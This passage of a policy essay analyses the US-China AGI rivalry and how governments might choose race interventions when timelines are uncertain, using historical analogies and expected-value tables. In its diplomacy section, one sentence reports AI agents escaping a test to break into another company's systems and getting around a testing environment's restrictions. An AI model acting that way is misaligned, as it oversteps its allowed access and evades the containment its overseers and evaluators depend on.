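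Others think China's position is changing, or that its public language conceals what its companies are doing. In April 2025, the engineer Zheng Nanning, who expects AGI to come from machines that act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported a system that feeds its own experience back into its training and that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Qian points out that neither organisation called this recursive self-improvement, as Silicon Valley would.

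Qian doesn't think Chinese companies are hiding anything. Automating programming saves money whether or not a company believes in AGI, and Chinese researchers have no reason to use American vocabulary for it. Secrecy is still possible. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If Chinese companies did the same, outsiders might not find out for some time. But a crash programme would need a lot of chips in a few places, and Transformer found no concerted government effort to bring them together.

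The evidence for a change is therefore stronger than the evidence for concealment, and it is stronger in official language than in official spending. Perhaps more important, a country can approach AGI without racing for it. If Chinese companies automate their own research for commercial reasons, the Chinese government could discover that AGI is close well before deciding how to respond.

### Four phases of an AGI rivalry

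*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reaches a similarly mixed view. It examines China's behaviour through four "lenses" and concludes that China's approach is a messy combination of all four. AGI is "moving up the priority list" in Beijing, but it isn't the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

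The study doesn't forecast when AGI will arrive. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and divides the rivalry into four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One country is on the cusp of AGI.
3. One country has AGI and the other doesn't.
4. Both countries have AGI.

Even the first phase assumes that China is pursuing AGI, which is the point in dispute. CNAS also warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. The two governments might then disagree about which phase they are in. Burdette and Demelash's work on preventive attack suggests that the third phase could be more dangerous than the second, since they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

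CNAS argues that AGI wouldn't automatically make a country dominant. A country would gain wealth or power only by using AGI for specific tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes that wouldn't work. This weakens the case for racing even if AGI is near.

The recommendations are harder to reconcile with one another. CNAS recommends that the United States open diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on the agenda. But it also recommends running an exercise to test how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. Chinese officials who read the last two proposals might well conclude that the two countries are in a race.

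### Two races against rivals who weren't running

The United States has twice sped up a weapons programme because it misjudged a rival. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Are you really in a race?* presents both cases as warnings about AGI.

In August 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and refugees from the Nazis feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided against one in June 1942, partly because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of materials and workers.

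The Germans dropped out because they expected a bomb to take longer to build than the war would last. The Americans didn't know this and kept working on theirs, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The essay suggests, as a guess, that the fear of a German bomb brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That fear was reasonable in 1941, before Germany had made its choice, but it became a serious mistake because nobody found out that Germany had decided not to pursue a bomb.

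The mistaken belief in a missile gap began with an official report in November 1957. Analysts at RAND worried that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, but in 1958 the Soviet Union decided not to build many missiles of the first type. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviets had only four. The low number surprised the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, as did the fact that the Soviets could have built far more since their first test and hadn't. He concluded that they probably weren't planning the conquest that he and his colleagues had assumed. China's scattered chips support the same kind of inference, though less strongly.

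In October 1961, an American official publicly corrected the mistake, saying in a speech that the United States knew there was no gap. According to the essay, Khrushchev took this as a deliberate humiliation, and it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Germany had no serious bomb programme, whereas China already makes models that are only months behind the best American ones. China's view of where those models are leading is uncertain, and satellite photographs can't settle that question as they settled the number of missiles. In 1942 and 1957, the US government was in charge of the programmes and could have slowed them once it learned the truth. American AI companies also race one another, and would keep doing so if China stopped.

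Underestimating a rival can also be harmful. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Concluding from the missile gap that China can't be racing would be the same kind of error as assuming that the Soviets were.

A false belief that a rival is racing can also come true. Rendall and colleagues think China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that it is. There are early signs of this pressure. The United States' 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. When it came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

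### Diplomacy since May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. At their next summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that the two remained far apart on wider rules. A fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

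None of these agreements requires the two governments to share a view on when AGI will arrive. A channel for discussing what went wrong in AI incidents is useful whether AGI is two years away or twenty, and both countries have had such incidents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British testing environment. Thorbecke would go further and let companies and researchers in the two countries share safety information directly. Tsinghua University and Brookings have already held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, according to CISS (2026), the Tsinghua centre that runs them, and direct sharing could build on these.

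A pause would be much harder to agree on while the two sides expect transformative AI at different times. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Many in Beijing probably see a pause as a way to keep China behind in ordinary AI, because they don't expect transformative AI soon. When Anthropic called for slower development in September, the state newspaper Global Times dismissed the call as a "Cold War" tactic, The Straits Times reported.

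American diplomats could try to convince Beijing that AGI is near, but that might lead China to start racing in earnest. They would do better to begin with the danger, which Chinese regulators have been writing about since 2024, and to say less about winning, though winning was Trump's public message in September.

Washington would also need to notice if Beijing began to expect transformative AI sooner. If Beijing lifted its limits on H200 imports, or moved scattered chips into a few very large data centres, that would be better evidence of such a change than another essay in *Qiushi*.

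## Choosing interventions when the date is uncertain

Governments have to choose race interventions while forecasters disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. A government needs to estimate how likely each horizon it takes seriously is, and how much a measure would achieve if that horizon turned out to be right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* calls the second quantity leverage. The two are easy to confuse because someone who urges a government to prepare for a two-year race may think such a race is likely, or may think it unlikely but believe that preparation would do the most good there.

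### A quick measure against a slow one

Suppose a government has the staff and political support for only one of two measures. One is a voluntary agreement that takes effect within months. The other is a law that takes five years and three months, like the one in the earlier example. The horizon counts as short if the race ends before the law takes effect. The benefits might be percentage points off the chance of catastrophe:

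| Measure | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Quick agreement | 10 | 4 |
| Slow law | 0 | 12 |

If p is the chance of a short horizon, the agreement is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) on average and the law is worth 12(1 − p). They are equal when 10p = 8(1 − p), which gives p = 8/18, or about 44 per cent. At p = 47 per cent, the long horizon is still more likely, but the agreement is worth 6.8 and the law only 6.4, so planning only for the more likely horizon would mean choosing the less valuable intervention.

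If transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each month until it arrives, the break-even point corresponds to a median of about six years until arrival. Oxford researcher Toby Ord put the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), so he should prefer the law. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median for AI that matches top experts was 2030 at the time, should prefer the agreement.

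Whether the law arrives in time depends on the true date, but the benefits also depend on what the companies believe. The agreement is worth 4 on a long horizon if companies know they have time and are already fairly careful. If they wrongly think transformative AI is near, the agreement might be worth 7, and it would be the better choice whenever p is above one third.

### Starting both, or starting one later

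A government that can afford both measures should start both, as long as neither interferes with the other. Together they are worth 10 on a short horizon and 16 on a long one.

If the government has only one budget for the two measures, whether to split it depends on how much of each measure's benefit half the budget buys. If half the budget buys half the benefit, splitting is never better than spending everything on the better measure. If it buys 70 per cent of the benefit, an even split is worth 7 on a short horizon and 11.2 on a long one, which is better than either measure alone when p is between about 10 and 71 per cent.

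Some measures interfere with each other. Suppose the quick measure is tighter chip controls, the slow one is a treaty, and the controls make the rival distrustful enough to cut the treaty's value from 12 to 6. Doing both is then worth 10 on either horizon, so the treaty alone is better if p is below about 17 per cent.

The government could also begin with the quick measure and replace it with the slow one if the race goes on. Let L be what the slow measure is worth on a long horizon after this late start. Beginning with the quick measure is better when p is above (12 − L)/(22 − L):

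| Value of the slow measure after a late start | Begin with the quick measure if p is above |
|---|---|
| 12 (waiting costs nothing) | 0% |
| 9 | 23% |
| 6 | 38% |
| 4 | 44% |

A late start does the most damage in races of medium length. Suppose a government begins two years late on a measure that needs five years of preparation. In a six-year race, the measure would have worked for one year and now never takes effect. In a twenty-year race, it works for 13 years instead of 15. The strongest reason to begin slow work immediately is therefore the chance that the race will last between five and ten years, not decades.

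### What avoiding a takeover is worth on each horizon

The example assumes that cutting risk by one percentage point is equally valuable whenever the race ends. In Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that the value varies, because the future that people save may be better on some timelines than on others.

They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, they expect rapid gains driven by software, no binding international agreement on transformative AI, and little use of AI in most industries. If it happens in 2035, governments and companies would have had a decade to get used to AI, and new companies or a government project might have overtaken today's leaders. If it happens in 2045, they expect a slower takeoff, with more time to use AI workers that people can still control.

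MacAskill and Taylor then estimated the chance of a future close to the best possible one, assuming that AI does not take over. Each multiplied four probabilities, and each probability assumes success on the rows above it:

| Chance of success (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
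| Enough people in power with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No major failure to reflect on values or reconcile them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth about 30 to 50 per cent more if research automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55 to 90 per cent more than if it comes in 2045. However, Taylor's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which would lower the 90 per cent to about 75 per cent.

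According to the note, the short horizon does worse mainly because a fast takeoff could let fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, and the long horizon mainly because China and other authoritarian states are likely to have more influence. But based on the concentration of power row alone, 2035 is only 5 to 8 per cent better than 2027. Most of the difference comes from the rows on values and reflection, which are the most speculative. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the last one.

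The low value of 2045 also depends heavily on Taylor's assumption that the chance of extreme concentration of power is 50 per cent if China gains a decisive advantage, compared with 7 to 22 per cent if the United States does. If the American figures applied to both countries, the values in the first row would be about 79, 92 and 94 per cent, and the latest date would be the safest. Chinese officials would presumably reject Taylor's assumption, so the estimate can't serve as common ground in a negotiation.

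MacAskill and Taylor concede that their estimates could easily have put the short horizon first if they had made them on a different day. They consider the method more important than the numbers. Even so, the choice between the agreement and the law would depend on the numbers if both reduce the risk of takeover. If the short horizon means 2027 and the long one 2035, the break-even chance rises from 44 per cent to between 51 and 55 per cent. If the long horizon means 2045, it is about 35 per cent on Taylor's published figures and 44 per cent on MacAskill's.

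According to the note, efforts to prevent a takeover probably have the most leverage if transformative AI is two to ten years away. People who can act immediately should focus on the shorter end of that range, and funders on the longer end, because large sums take time to spend well. By the same reasoning, a regulator with trained inspectors should prepare them for a race that ends soon, while a fund for new inspection technology should plan for a longer one.

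For efforts to improve the future in other ways, the note tentatively favours focusing on horizons of more than ten years. Such efforts are wasted if AI takes over, which MacAskill and Taylor think is less likely in a longer race. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60 per cent on a short horizon and 85 per cent on a long one, the same improvement is worth about 1.4 times as much on the long one. Pledges to share a windfall from AI are one such effort. But firms sign them more readily while the windfall seems remote, so a government that wants them for a long race still has reason to seek them now.

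### The case for weighting short horizons

If the race ends in two years, few other people will have had time to act, so each contribution adds to a small total. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this argument from neglect into a formula. It assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort spent on it. One more unit of work then adds less as total effort grows. Extra work on AI that arrives soon (S), compared with extra work on AI that arrives later (L), is worth:

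p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total effort each problem will receive. "Soon" meant within 20 years of 2015, and "later" meant the following 50 years. The median estimates from Cotton-Barratt's colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, so work on the less likely case was worth about three times as much.

Cotton-Barratt also argued in reply that if early work attracts more people, who attract more in turn, its benefit depends on how much it adds to what people have already done. Under that assumption, the colleagues' estimates make work for the later case about 1.5 times as valuable. Both results are fragile because only five to eight people estimated each term. Combining their lowest answers in the first formula gives 0.12, and their highest gives 153.

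The argument from neglect also applies better to research than to race policy. A second team working on the same safety problem may add little, but a second country joining an inspection agreement can make the first country's participation worthwhile.

The near future is easier to predict, which is another reason to focus on short horizons. If the race ends soon, a government already knows which companies are ahead and roughly how they build their systems. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), thought that specific research done decades early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Rules can become just as outdated. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year.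 After five years at that rate, a fixed limit on training computing power would allow models that once needed 243 times as much.

But this is a reason to choose flexible measures, not to ignore long horizons. Ord pointed out that money, influence and other general-purpose resources lose the least value when plans change. Inspectors who can examine any data centre will still be useful if today's leading companies fail.

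People who favour planning for short horizons also argue that a government can turn to long-term plans later if the race continues, but can't prepare for a race that has already ended. The table of late starts shows that if the slow measure keeps three quarters of its value when started late, beginning with the quick one is better even when the chance of a short horizon is only 25 per cent. Being able to switch is worth much less if preparation takes many years.

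### The case for weighting long horizons

Some measures take years because each step depends on the one before. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to develop tools for checking an AI treaty:

| Tool | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Can start at once |
| Secure processors in tamper-proof cases, added to existing chips | 1–3 years |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including time to replace old ones |
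| Chips that can run AI models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |

Building a data centre that both sides trust could take years of joint work, since each might suspect the other of hiding flaws in the hardware. The Institute for Progress in Washington wrote in August 2026 that, even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on such technology.

Scher and Thiergart think that governments that wanted an agreement badly enough could often make up for missing verification technology by giving inspectors more access. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort. However, countries that distrust each other find unrestricted inspections hardest to accept. IFP warns that without better tools, governments might have to shut down data centres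 entirely, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

Resources can also grow. Forethought notes that the effective altruism movement, which works on AI risk among other causes, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Over ten years, such growth would multiply its resources by between 2.6 and 9.3. This doesn't justify saving everything for later. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found that strategies that do well in many scenarios also favour spending faster, although its model represents other people's research poorly. In race policy, the AI companies are growing too, so a regulator whose budget doubles while the industry's revenue increases tenfold has not become more powerful.

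Political conditions may improve as well. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord argues that the United States and China may become willing to ban superintelligence once leaders can see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it. Mass unemployment could also make slowing AI popular with voters.

Opportunities to intervene can disappear, though. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that a rule on training AI would now need to cover only a few organisations in either country, but that a rule agreed in five years might no longer be effective. Forethought expects people worried about AI risk to have less access to decision-makers if governments or Chinese developers take the lead. Ord himself notes that AI that improves itself could make five years' progress in one, without the smaller accidents that would have alarmed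 the public. A government that waits for public alarm is therefore relying on gradual progress.

### Planning across a broad range

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that neither a short nor a long horizon is a sound basis for planning. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and many are unsure themselves. His own median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that it will arrive between three and 100 years from now. He warns governments against picking whichever credible date is most convenient or waiting for experts to agree, which may not happen until the technology arrives.

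Ord compares this to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case it has only a year, which is too little time to build earthworks to divert the lava. It should also start on the earthworks, because they will protect it better if the eruption comes later. In a race, the evacuation plan might correspond to an emergency agreement that uses human inspectors, and the earthworks to a treaty that uses purpose-built monitoring hardware.

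A wide spread of dates reduces the value of slow projects less than people often assume. With a one-in-five chance that AI arrives within five years, a five-year project keeps about 80 per cent of its value. If a treaty takes five years and would be worth twice as much as a quick measure, it is still worth about 1.6 times as much on average. Ord thinks people avoid such projects partly because they would feel foolish if AI arrived first. Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2015 that people would also avoid preparing for an unlikely early arrival, because the work would usually look wasted afterwards. Neither fear is a good guide to which measure is worth more on average.

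Ord wants governments to give short horizons more weight than their probabilities alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them, but he suspects that the AI safety community may already give them too much. How much extra weight is right is largely a matter of judgement. *Timelines to what?* begins with an estimate that 15 per cent of the importance of future AI decisions falls before 2029 and 40 per cent after 2036. It then triples the weight of the first period and divides that of the last by three, which changes the shares to 44 and 13 per cent. The post says these multipliers may be totally wrong. With multipliers of 1.5 and two thirds, the shares would be about 24 and 28 per cent.

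These weighted shares aren't probabilities. If a government used the 44 per cent as p when choosing between the agreement and the law, it would count leverage twice, because the benefits in that example already include leverage.

Whether planners assume a single date or a range of dates matters most for risky measures. *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, December 2022) sorted policies by whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. If before, it recommended working with the few leading companies, accepting riskier strategies and expecting little from national governments. If after, it recommended working with governments and building a safety community in China. A commenter objected that gambles tend to look good only to people who are too sure of the date. Sabotaging a rival's data centres is one such gamble, since it makes an enemy in exchange for a delay that matters little if the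 race is long.

simeon_c replied that large funders should hedge across dates, but that a single organisation would find this too costly and should pick a date to work towards. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, likewise argues that people should specialise in different horizons even when they agree on the probabilities. A government could have its testing agency prepare for a race that ends in two years while its diplomats and engineers work on a treaty for one that lasts ten. The danger is that every agency prepares for the same date.

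IFP's proposals for the United States come close to such a portfolio. They include prototypes of monitoring technology, a fully verifiable data centre and work with China on shared guidelines. IFP chose all of these to be useful even if AI never automates its own research. But it also recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. These controls may strengthen China's own chip industry in the long run, so recommending them assumes a short race.
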